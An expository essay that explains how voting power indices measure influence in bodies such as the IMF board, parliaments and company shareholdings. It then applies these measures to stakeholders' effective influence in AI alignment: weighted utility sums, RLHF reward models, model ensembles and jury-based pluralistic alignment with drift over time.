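In 1977 Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley–Shubik index to bodies in which some members have already agreed to act together. His version counts only the orders in which the members of a bloc arrive one after another. In the body where A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a proposal needs 51, a bloc of B and C leaves four of the six orders: ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA. A is pivotal in two of them, and B and C in one each.

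| Share of power (%) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | 67 | 17 | 17 |
| B and C form a bloc | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A and C form a bloc | 75 | 0 | 25 |

C gains equally from either alliance, but B loses all its power if C joins A. An alliance can therefore change the distribution of power as much as a new allocation of votes would.

Most directors on the IMF's 25-member Executive Board, which handles daily business, represent formal blocs of countries called constituencies. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) measures the effect of these blocs with an index that Felsenthal proposed in 2016. The index assumes that members want to share a prize with as few partners as possible, so it counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members and divides the power in each one equally.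 For example, if {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} can both win, members 1 and 2 each have half the power and the others have none.

One application of the index covers 188 countries as of March 2025, leaving out Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, whose dealings with the International Monetary Fund were on hold. When countries vote separately at a 50 per cent threshold, the smallest winning coalitions have nine members. Only 77 countries belong to any of these coalitions, and six countries have 66 per cent of the power. When countries vote through constituencies, seven directors are enough to win, only 38 countries have any power, and the same six have 64.3 per cent.

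| | Votes | Power voting separately, 50% threshold (%) | Power with constituencies, 50% threshold (%) | Power with constituencies, 85% threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| Japan | 309,657 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| France | 203,003 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Italy | 152,152 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Canada | 111,691 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Spain | 96,807 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
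| Guatemala | 5,738 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

At the 50 per cent threshold, Guatemala gains power because it shares a constituency with Spain and Mexico, while Canada has none because its constituency never belongs to a winning coalition of seven. These results need caution. Guatemala's figure depends on which members of its constituency would be enough to complete a majority, but a director has to cast the constituency's votes as a unit. Counting only the smallest coalitions suits parties dividing cabinet posts better than it suits a board that approves loans, where an extra supporter takes nothing from the others. This method also makes the United States and Japan equal at 50 per cent, whereas the Banzhaf index for the Board of Governors gives the United States four times as much power as Japan. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues acknowledge that informal consensus and other unwritten factors can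 affect decisions.

### Positions and distances

Owen and Lloyd Shapley developed a spatial index in 1989 that uses members' positions instead of fixed blocs. It places members on a policy map with, for example, taxation on one axis and foreign policy on the other. Each proposal points in a random direction, members join in order of how far they lie in that direction, and the pivotal member is found as before.

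With three members and majority rule, the pivotal member is the middle one along the chosen direction. A member's share of the power is therefore the angle at its corner of the triangle the three form, divided by 180 degrees. If the members are equally far apart, each has a third of the power. If one sits almost between the other two, so that the angles are 120, 30 and 30 degrees, it has two thirds and the others have a sixth each, even though each member has one vote.

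Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt took another approach in 1999 and measured how close decisions come to what a member wants. If Δᵢ is the average distance between member i's preferred policy and the outcome, and Δ_d is the same average for a member whose vote never matters, then the member's strategic power is:

Ψᵢ = (Δ_d − Δᵢ) / Δ_d

Suppose there are two possible outcomes, one unit apart, and three members decide by majority. If each is equally likely to want either outcome, a member gets its way three quarters of the time, so its average distance from the outcome is 1/4. A powerless member gets its way half the time, so its average distance is 1/2. The formula for strategic power therefore gives 1/2, which is also each member's absolute Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover prove that strategic power always equals the absolute Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant if positions are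 random and the space of policies is perfectly symmetric.

They welcome the measure as a way to add preferences to the Banzhaf index, but note that its results depend heavily on the choice of policy space and probabilities. The measure can also count luck as power. A member with no vote can get a positive score if its views happen to match those of the majority, because it will then be close to most outcomes.

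Assumptions about countries' preferences can greatly change measures of power in the IMF. Petróczy reports that Aleskerov and colleagues built an index in 2008 from countries' regional ties and economic integration. At an 85 per cent threshold, the index gave the constituency of the Netherlands more power than the United States, although only the United States has enough votes to block a decision alone.

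### Coalitions that are unlikely to form

An index can also weight each coalition by how easily its members could work together. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, call this weight cohesion and add it to both main indices. In their Shapley–Shubik version, they multiply the usual weight of every coalition that includes a given member, even the member alone, by that coalition's cohesion. The member's score is the share of the total of these weights that comes from coalitions in which it has a swing. They then rescale all members' scores to sum to 100 per cent.

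Pitz and Ferraz illustrate the method with the West German parliament of 1980, where the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) had 226 seats, the Social Democrats (SPD) 218 and the Free Democrats (FDP) 53. Any two parties together had a majority, so each has a third of the power on the ordinary index. Pitz and Ferraz set a coalition's cohesion at 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between its most left-wing and most right-wing parties on a ten-point scale. They place the SPD at 3, the FDP at 5.5 and the CDU/CSU at 7. They then move the FDP to 6.5 to represent its shift to the right in 1982, when it left the SPD to govern with the CDU/CSU.

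| | Seats | Ordinary index (%) | Cohesion index, FDP at 5.5 (%) | Cohesion index, FDP at 6.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 226 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 38.7 |
| SPD | 218 | 33.3 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| FDP | 53 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 39.4 |

The SPD loses almost seven percentage points of power without losing a seat, a change the ordinary index cannot capture. The example is an illustration rather than a test, because Pitz and Ferraz chose the FDP's two positions knowing the outcome.

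The method can also exclude a party that no other party will work with. In the German parliament elected in 2025, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) has 23 per cent of the power on the ordinary index. Its power falls to zero if every coalition that includes it is given a cohesion of zero. When the method also takes ideological distance into account, the CDU/CSU's share rises from 40 to about 55 per cent.

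The results can depend on whether an alliance counts as one member or its parties count separately. In the French parliament of 2024, excluding both the far right and the left-wing alliance leaves 243 of 577 seats, so no majority can form and every party's power is zero. If La France Insoumise, a radical-left party in the alliance, counts separately and only it and the far right are excluded, the remaining parties have 367 seats and can form a majority in several ways.

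### Shareholders and the EU budget

Dennis Leech tested the two main indices on several hundred British companies in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002). He calculated the power of each company's largest shareholders under different assumptions about the small shareholdings missing from his data. He compared the results with accepted views about when a minority holding gives its owner control. British takeover rules, for example, treat 30 per cent of the votes as control.

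Leech found that the Banzhaf index matched these views much better. For a 30 per cent holding among countless small ones, it is close to 100 per cent, while the Shapley–Shubik index is 43 per cent. The Banzhaf index also responds strongly to other large holdings, so the power of a shareholder with 20 per cent falls from nearly 100 per cent to a third if two others have 15 per cent each.

Leech's benchmark was expert opinion about control, not a record of who won disputed votes. Low turnout could also explain part of the result. If half the small shareholders never vote, a 20 per cent holding becomes a third of the votes cast, and its Shapley–Shubik index doubles from 25 to 50 per cent. A wider problem is that shareholders can control companies indirectly, through chains in which one company owns part of another that owns part of a third. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino,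 Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these chains. They can extend a shareholder's control well beyond its direct holdings, so an index based on one company's share register can fail to identify who controls that company.

Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén examined a different outcome, the division of the EU budget, in *What Determines EU Decision Making?* (2004). They regressed each member state's share of spending on its voting power and measures of need, such as the size of its farm sector and its relative income. They attributed at least 60 per cent of spending to power and the rest to need. When they used power measures that allowed for similar preferences and cooperation between countries, the share attributed to power rose to about 90 per cent.

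This is some of the best evidence that voting power affects who gets what, but it concerns P-power, since a budget is a prize to divide. It does not show that an index predicts which laws pass. Le Breton, Montero and Zaporozhets argued in 2012 that the nucleolus fits the division of money better than the usual choice, the Shapley–Shubik index. Larger countries also have more voting power and receive more of many kinds of spending, so unless a regression controls well for size, its estimate of the effect of power can include an effect of size. The increase from 60 to 90 per cent also supports the critics' point that preferences matter.

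### Leaving, withholding money and acting alone

In 1965 France stopped attending meetings of the Council of the European Economic Community in a dispute partly over the planned extension of majority voting. It had four of the 17 votes, too few to block a proposal alone. The boycott ended with the Luxembourg compromise of 1966, and Garrett and Tsebelis note that for the next two decades the Council in effect needed unanimity to act. Luxembourg, which had no a priori power under the written rule until 1973, therefore had a veto in practice.

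Bargaining theory represents this kind of influence by the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. In John Nash's solution, published in 1950, two sides who value money equally each receive their disagreement payoff and split the remaining gain equally. If A and B can earn 100 together but nothing alone, each gets 50. If A can later earn 40 alone, the gain from agreement falls to 60, so A gets 40 + 30 = 70 and B gets 30.

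Suppose A and B are the only members of a body that requires unanimity. Each has half the power on both indices before and after the change, although A's share of the earnings has risen from 50 to 70. No voting index reflects this kind of drift, because each is calculated from the voting rule, which has not changed. Adding blocs or preferences to an index helps only if someone notices that members' alternatives have changed and enters new data.

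The effect of an alternative also depends on whether a side receives it while the dispute continues or only by leaving for good, a distinction Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky drew in 1986. In the example, income of 40 during the dispute raises A's share to 70. A permanent exit worth 40 changes nothing, because A already gets 50 by staying, so its threat to leave is not credible. An exit worth 60 would force B to give A 60.

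Withholding money can be costly for an organisation without changing its decision. When UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying its dues, which were more than a fifth of the budget. The United States had one vote, like every other member, and the threat to UNESCO's funding had not stopped the other members from approving the admission.

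At the IMF, a country that builds up large reserves depends less on the Fund's loans and loses less if negotiations fail. Its bargaining position can therefore improve for years while its votes and Banzhaf index stay the same. Reserves also have little weight in the quota formula.

### Counting capabilities

Scholars of international relations have tried to measure states' resources directly. The best-known measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars and the states that fight them. The index averages a state's shares of the world totals for six indicators: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

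A state with 20 per cent of the world's population and urban population, 50 per cent of its steel, 25 per cent of its energy consumption and 10 per cent of its military spending and personnel would score 22.5 per cent. If its share of steel fell to 20 per cent, its score would drop by five points, whether or not steel mattered to its influence. The equal weights are simple and allow comparisons between states over two centuries, but there is little reason to expect steel and soldiers to matter equally in loan negotiations.

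Michael Beckley criticised such measures in *The Power of Nations* (2018) because they count a country's resources without subtracting the cost of feeding, policing and protecting its people. They therefore tend to overstate the power of large, poor countries. He proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person instead. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the less populous country scores four times as high on Beckley's measure.

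Researchers can use capability indices to measure drift by comparing a state's share of capability with its share of votes at two dates. But these indices don't measure a state's alternatives to an agreement. A small state with a second lender may be able to reject the IMF's terms, while a much larger state with no other source of money may have to accept them. To measure the disagreement point, researchers must estimate what each member would get if a particular negotiation failed, which can differ by issue.

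## From a stakeholder's stated weight to its influence on an AI system

A stakeholder's stated weight is the share that the designers of an AI system give it in the system's objective. Its effective influence is how much the system's outputs would change if its preferences changed or dropped out. A share of 30 per cent means something different in each of three designs:

| Design | What the system combines | Meaning of a 30 per cent share |
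|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Each stakeholder's utility for each outcome | A multiplier of 0.3 on one stakeholder's utilities |
| Pooled training | Many people's judgments, which train a single reward model | 30 per cent of the people, or of the judgments |
| Vote among models | The choices of a separate model for each stakeholder | 30 per cent of the votes |

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices apply directly only to the vote among models.

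### Weighted sums and the problem of scale

A utility is a number that represents how much a stakeholder values an outcome. Suppose stakeholder A has a weight of 0.7 and stakeholder B a weight of 0.3, and the system scores each plan by multiplying each stakeholder's utility by their weight and adding the results. The first plan has a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the second has a utility of 0 for A and 5 for B. The first plan scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the second scores 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the system chooses B's plan even though A has more than twice B's weight.

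When the two conflict, a stakeholder's effective share is its weight times the range of its utilities, divided by the sum of these products for all stakeholders. A's share is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, and B's is about 68 per cent. To give A 70 per cent with these utilities, the designers would have to set A's weight at about 0.92 and B's at about 0.08.

This is a mistake only if the ranges are arbitrary. Multiplying all of B's utilities by five leaves B's preferences unchanged, so a larger range may reflect only the choice of units. But if B really has five times as much at stake, a designer who wants to maximise total benefit should let the larger range count.

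### Normalising by range or variance

Designers can remove arbitrary units by rescaling the utilities before applying the weights. Range normalisation divides each stakeholder's utilities by the difference in utility between its best and worst options. It assumes that moving from worst to best matters equally to everyone. In the example, A would regain its 70 per cent share.

The method is sensitive to extreme options. If the designers add a third plan that A rates at −9, A's range grows from 1 to 10, and the normalised difference between the two original plans falls from 1 to 0.1. A then loses nine tenths of its influence over the choice between them, even though the system may never select the third plan.

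Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation of a stakeholder's utilities across all the options. It assumes the typical spread should be equal for everyone, and it gives more influence to stakeholders who care about few options. Suppose stakeholder C gives one of ten options a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while D gives five of them a utility of 1 and the rest 0.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
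| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Preferred option after range normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Preferred option after variance normalisation | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With equal weights, C has half the pull in a conflict under range normalisation and 62.5 per cent under variance normalisation. The result also depends on how the designers list the options. If they add four near-copies of C's favourite, that option's normalised value falls from 3.3 to 2.1.

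Neither method can measure how much a stakeholder has at stake. When Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare total welfare in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, they assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. This limits each person's range, but someone whose utilities run only from 0.4 to 0.6 still has less influence on the total than someone whose utilities span the whole scale.

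Multiplying utilities instead of adding them avoids the problem of units. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the first response has the larger product (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). If one half's utilities were five times as large, both products would be five times as large and the ranking would stay the same. But the product requires a meaningful zero for each stakeholder, such as the disagreement point in Nash's bargaining solution.

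### When stakeholders have different beliefs

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. John Harsanyi proved that when stakeholders share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that this result fails when their beliefs differ. His motivating case was countries or companies that might build a powerful machine together if they could agree on how far it should serve each of them.

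*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement. No fixed weights can produce it.

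Under Critch's theorem, a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each stakeholder's initial weight by the probability that the stakeholder gave to what the machine has since observed:

new weight of i ∝ initial weight of i × probability that i gave to the observations

Suppose two stakeholders start with weights of 1/2 each. The first gives an event a probability of 0.8, the second gives it 0.4, and the event occurs. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.4 and 0.2, so the new weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 2/3 and 1/3. The policy must also use each stakeholder's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that stakeholder.

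The proof treats the initial weights as probabilities. Maximising the weighted sum before any observations is equivalent to planning for a world in which a biased coin has decided whose beliefs are true. As evidence arrives, these probabilities change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, and the weights change with them.

Each stakeholder accepts the arrangement because it expects to gain from it. If the event in the example had not occurred, the weights would have become 1/4 and 3/4. The first stakeholder expects an average weight of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 58 per cent. The second also expects about 58 per cent, based on its own probabilities.

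After ten such events, with the same probabilities each time, the first stakeholder would have 99.9 per cent of the weight. A stakeholder that gave zero probability to something that happened would lose its weight permanently. A group that predicts badly could therefore lose influence over questions of value, even though accurate forecasting may be irrelevant to them. Critch and Russell acknowledge that stakeholders must also remain willing to honour the agreement after its implicit bets have been settled. They assume that each stakeholder knows the others' beliefs and still disagrees, and they leave open what happens if stakeholders keep some control over the machine.

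Stakeholders who adopt this rule agree in advance to how the weights will change, so the change is not unplanned drift. An auditor should compare the current weights with those the rule prescribes for the observations so far. In the example, weights of 60 and 40 per cent would be about seven percentage points from the agreed weights, even though they are closer to the original 50 and 50 than the agreed weights are.

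### One reward model for everyone

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare pairs of responses from a language model and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant way to align language models using human preferences.

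Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is:

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The formula assumes a single reward for each response, so it treats disagreement as noise. When annotators' preferences actually differ, training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

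Halpern and colleagues prove that a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response any score. This follows because predicted success rises with the reward, and at the best fit, each response's average predicted success against the alternatives equals its actual average success, which is its Borda score.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses P, Q, R, and the other 40 per cent rank them Q, R, P.

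| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who rank it first (%) | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Borda score (%) | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fitted reward (P set to 0) | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

Most annotators prefer P, but Q has the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, which some regard as a fair compromise and others as a bias towards blandness.

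The strength of the later training also matters. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each response, moderate training on these rewards makes it answer Q 51 per cent of the time and P 38 per cent. Training ten times as strong raises Q to about 95 per cent, so a small difference in reward can almost eliminate the majority's favourite.

### Why a share of annotators is not a share of influence

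In the example, P gets the highest reward only if the larger group has more than two thirds of the annotators. Q still gets the highest reward when the group's share rises from 55 to 65 per cent, but P overtakes it when the share rises from 65 to 68 per cent. As in a voting body, a change in weight may have no effect until it crosses a threshold, although here the threshold comes from the annotators' rankings and the available responses rather than a stated rule.

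The choice of candidate responses can move this threshold. If R is left out, P wins with 60 per cent. Adding three paraphrases of P also puts it ahead of Q, by 54 per cent to 52, even though the annotators and their opinions stay the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but designers must then decide how to measure closeness.

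A group's share of the annotators can also differ from its share of the data. If 20 per cent of annotators each make four times as many comparisons as the others, they provide half of all comparisons.

Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they train the reward model. Training then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. P wins both of its contests, so the larger group gets its favourite. Taking the majority vote first may look like routine data cleaning, but it can change the result even when the annotators and their opinions stay the same. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training objectives as implicit voting rules and lists auditing learned rules among the field's open problems.

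Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. With one comparison from each annotator, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator would be enough to identify the mix of opinions.

Without this information, pooled training can lose much of the achievable average utility in the worst case. Let η measure how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. For large η, the best response can provide at least about η times the average utility of the Borda winner. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit by choosing a mix of responses that no other mix beats head-to-head. In the example, it always chooses P. Any group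 with more than half the comparisons and an agreed favourite would get that favourite every time, so the method with the best guarantee for average utility can leave a large minority with no influence.

### Preferences that training can reverse

Annotators may not get the ranking they want even when they all agree. A linear reward model scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it can never put the middle response first, even if every annotator prefers it.

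Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that standard training can contradict a unanimous preference even when each annotator's own ranking fits a linear reward. The model has to fit all the comparisons with one set of parameters, and fitting many of them can outweigh fitting the one on which everyone agrees. Training can also contradict majority preferences that are consistent with one another. Nasipuri and colleagues report that the proof contains an incorrect value but can be corrected. Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that more flexible polynomial rewards have the same problem.

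Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far the reward model must depart from linearity to respect these preferences by adding a separate correction to each response and minimising the total size of the corrections. In the three-response example, adding slightly more than 1 to the middle response is enough. The corrections cannot help with responses outside the training data, so they developed a method that uses corrections during training but deploys only the linear part. On a dataset of real annotators' preferences, this method contradicted about 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than standard linear training.

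The proofs show that reversals can happen, but not how common they are in commercial systems, where developers often train the features along with the reward. They also show that no share of the annotators, even 100 per cent, guarantees a group influence.

### Matching annotators to a population

Survey researchers correct unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to annotators. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, but one supplies two thirds of the annotators and the other supplies one third. Their weights are 0.75 and 1.5. The second weight is twice the first, so adding one copy of each judgment from the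 under-represented group restores the balance.

They tested the method on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators of two types. One type was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely by the same amount. They trained language models on a balanced set of judgments, two unbalanced sets and a set corrected by copying, five times each.

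For offensive language, the corrected models' predicted probabilities were about as accurate as those of models trained on balanced data. They remained so as the difference between the types grew, while the unbalanced models became less accurate. The models' yes-or-no classifications hardly differed, so checking only the final labels would not have shown the improvement. The results for hate speech, which was much rarer, were unclear across all tweets but more promising for ambiguous ones.

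The simulation favoured the method because annotator type explained every systematic difference in judgment. In practice, weighting helps only if the characteristics used, such as age or education, are related to how people judge. It also restores a group's share of the data but does not guarantee the group a matching influence on responses. In the example with P, Q and R, correcting the larger group's share from 70 to 60 per cent would change the top response, but correcting it from 60 to 50 per cent would not.

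Whether annotators should match a population depends on their role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, in which case population shares are irrelevant. They may provide evidence about facts or public opinion, and if the evidence is about public opinion, the sample should reflect the public. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, which depends on representative selection and the designers' consent to be bound. A company that reweights its annotators but overrules them whenever it disagrees has better evidence about the public, but has not given the public authority over the system.

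### Votes among separate models

Developers can instead train a separate model for each stakeholder and let the models vote. If the models vote yes or no on an action, with fixed weights and a decision threshold, this is an ordinary weighted voting game and the usual formulas apply. For example, with weights of 40, 35 and 25 per cent and a simple majority, each stakeholder has a third of the power on both indices.

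The same weights can give a model different power when there are more than two possible outputs. Suppose each model independently picks one of three outputs at random, and the output with the most votes wins. When all three models disagree, the choice of the model with 40 per cent of the votes wins. That model's choice therefore wins 78 per cent of the time overall, compared with 56 per cent for each of the others. With two outputs, each model's choice would win 75 per cent of the time.

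Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, calculate both indices for groups of models, called ensembles, that choose a label by plurality vote and break ties at random. A coalition of models scores 1 if it chooses the correct label and 0 if it does not. In a tie, it scores the chance of picking the correct label. A model's index is its average effect on this score. When there are two possible labels and n models, of which c are right and m are wrong, the Banzhaf values are:

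- each correct model: (C(n, m) + 1) / 2ⁿ
- each incorrect model: −(C(n, c) − 1) / 2ⁿ

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m models from n. If two of three models are right, each correct model has a value of (3 + 1)/8 = 0.5, and the wrong one has −(3 − 1)/8 = −0.25. For more than two labels, Sarpe and colleagues use generating functions to avoid examining every coalition.

The calculations took less than a second for two-label ensembles of up to 150 models. On one dataset, the resulting ranking of models was negatively correlated with the ranking from an ordinary majority game, while on another the two rankings agreed closely.

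The method cannot yet measure stakeholders' power in general. It gives every model one vote, and Sarpe and colleagues say that extending it to unequal weights is not straightforward. It also measures how much a model helps the ensemble find a known correct label, but a dispute between stakeholders may have no correct answer. For a small body, an auditor could avoid both problems by listing every combination of votes and counting how often each stakeholder can change the output. Ten stakeholders and five possible outputs produce about 9.8 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check.

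### The removal test

For weighted sums and pooled training, an auditor can measure a group's influence by removing its input and running the system again. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines this comparison formally for cooperative games. If v(N) is the result with everyone included, group g's score is v(N) − v(N without g).

An AI system produces many outputs, so the auditor first chooses a set of prompts and a measure of difference. One suitable measure uses the same formula as MAL: half the sum of the absolute differences between each response's probability before and after removing the group's judgments. Averaging this measure over all the prompts gives the group's effective influence. Instead of removing the judgments, the auditor can alter them, for example by replacing them with coin tosses, which keeps the amount of data the same.

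In the example with P, Q and R, under moderate training, replacing one group's judgments with coin tosses has these effects:

| Probability of each response (%) | P | Q | R | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judgments kept | 38 | 51 | 11 | |
| Larger group (60%) replaced | 17 | 53 | 30 | 21 |
| Smaller group (40%) replaced | 66 | 25 | 9 | 28 |

The group with 40 per cent of the annotators has more influence than the group with 60 per cent. The contrast is greater if the auditor deletes each group's judgments in turn and looks only at the top response. Deleting the smaller group's judgments changes the top response from Q to P, while deleting the larger group's judgments leaves it as Q.

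For a weighted sum, the test only requires the system to choose again with one weight set to zero. With pooled training, the auditor must train a new reward model and language model for each group removed. Testing ten groups takes 11 training runs, including one with everyone, or 55 if the auditor repeats each run five times to average out randomness. The auditor needs to repeat at least the run with everyone, because outputs can change between runs by chance. Testing only the reward model would take less computation, but it could miss small differences that later training magnifies.

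A group can score zero and still have power. If three models all vote for the same label, removing any one changes nothing, so all three score zero even though together they determine the result. In Sarpe and colleagues' game, each has a Banzhaf value of 0.25, because the Banzhaf value also counts smaller coalitions. The scores can also add up to more than the total effect. If a result requires all three to agree, removing any one prevents it, so each gets full credit.

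Averaging over all coalitions solves the first problem, and the Shapley value also makes the scores add up to the total. But ten groups have 1,024 coalitions, so a complete calculation would take 1,024 training runs instead of 11. Combining groups reduces the number of runs but changes what the scores measure. Two groups with identical opinions may each score zero alone but have a large score together. Naudot and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different groupings, so an auditor who wants to measure drift must keep the same groups at both dates.

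## Tracking drift in stakeholders' shares over time

The weights in an AI objective can go out of date just as IMF quotas do. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns against assuming that a system's stakeholders will stay the same throughout its use, because groups come and go and their values change. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) offers the nearest published remedy, a system that keeps a jury of models, each predicting one person's preferences, and regularly replaces the oldest with models of newly recruited people. The system tracks changes in what people value, but not in what a group is entitled to or could win by bargaining.

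### A jury that renews itself

Because training a separate reward model for every juror would be expensive, Freedman uses a small set of shared reward functions, called bases, and gives each person their own weights on them. If one basis scores how caring a response is and another how much it respects authority, a person with weights of 1.2 and −0.4 likes caring responses and mildly dislikes ones that respect authority. Developers learn the bases once, from a large set of comparisons. To add a juror later, they only have to estimate that person's weights, and research Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough.

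When the system has to respond, a language model writes several candidate responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place rankings. Near-copies of a response don't split its support under this rule. This matters because language models often produce clusters of similar responses.

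Developers update the jury using a sliding window. In each period, they recruit N people and drop everyone recruited ω or more periods ago. The jury therefore has ωN members, N from each of the latest ω periods.

### How far the jury can lag behind

Freedman proves a limit on the distance between the jury's preferences and those of the current population:

distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

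Distance here means the smallest average amount individual preferences would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Estimation error is the average mistake in the jurors' fitted preferences, and sampling error comes from using a limited number of people. The last term, staleness, depends on δ, the most the population's preferences can move in one period. This period's recruits are up to date, last period's are out of date by at most δ, and the oldest are out of date by at most (ω − 1)δ. These limits average (ω − 1)δ/2.

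A longer window makes the jury larger but includes jurors recruited earlier. With six bases, Freedman expects the sampling error to shrink roughly with the fifth root of the number of jurors, so halving it would take about 32 times as many jurors. The table assumes, for illustration, a sampling error of 0.3 with one period's recruits, and leaves out estimation error.

| Window (periods) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
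|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 0.300 | 0.261 | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.217 | 0.210 |
| Staleness if δ = 0.02 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Total if δ = 0.02 | 0.300 | 0.271 | 0.261 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.260 |
| Total if δ = 0.04 | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.310 |

The best window is four or five periods in the slower case and two or three when values change twice as fast. In practice, developers would have to guess δ when choosing the window.

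The bound compares people only by their weights on the original bases. If a new concern appears that no combination of the bases can express, neither the jury nor the bound will reflect it. The bound measures how closely the jury resembles the population, not how closely their decisions agree, and a single juror can sometimes change the result of a vote.

### Jurors from three centuries

Freedman had no data on future values, so she tested the system on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She took her six bases (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) from a questionnaire that psychologists use to study moral views. She divided each century's people into two groups, such as 75 per cent traditionalists and 25 per cent reformists in the 16th. She estimated each simulated person's weights from 20 comparisons they made. The estimates matched the true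 preferences on 86 to 91 per cent of response pairs.

Juries of 30 then chose among ten responses to each of three questions, on women's rights, marriage and witchcraft trials. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and applied four voting rules. Juries from a single century usually had the same most frequent winner under every rule (seven cases out of nine), but juries with ten members from each century did so on only one question of the three. On whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, the most frequent winners were:

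| Jury | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | No, men should rule | No, men should rule |
| 20th century | Extend the vote to women who earned it in wartime | Extend the vote to women who earned it in wartime |
| 21st century | Yes, without conditions | Yes, without conditions |
| Mixed | No, men should rule | Extend the vote to women who earned it in wartime |

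The 16th-century jurors made up a third of the jury, and their preferred answer won under two of the four voting rules. A likely reason is that they agreed with each other much more than the other groups did, which concentrated their first-place votes. The average correlation between two jurors' rankings was 0.74 among the 16th-century jurors, 0.08 among the 20th-century jurors and 0.50 among the 21st-century jurors. Outdated jurors can therefore have more influence than their share of the jury, depending on the voting rule.

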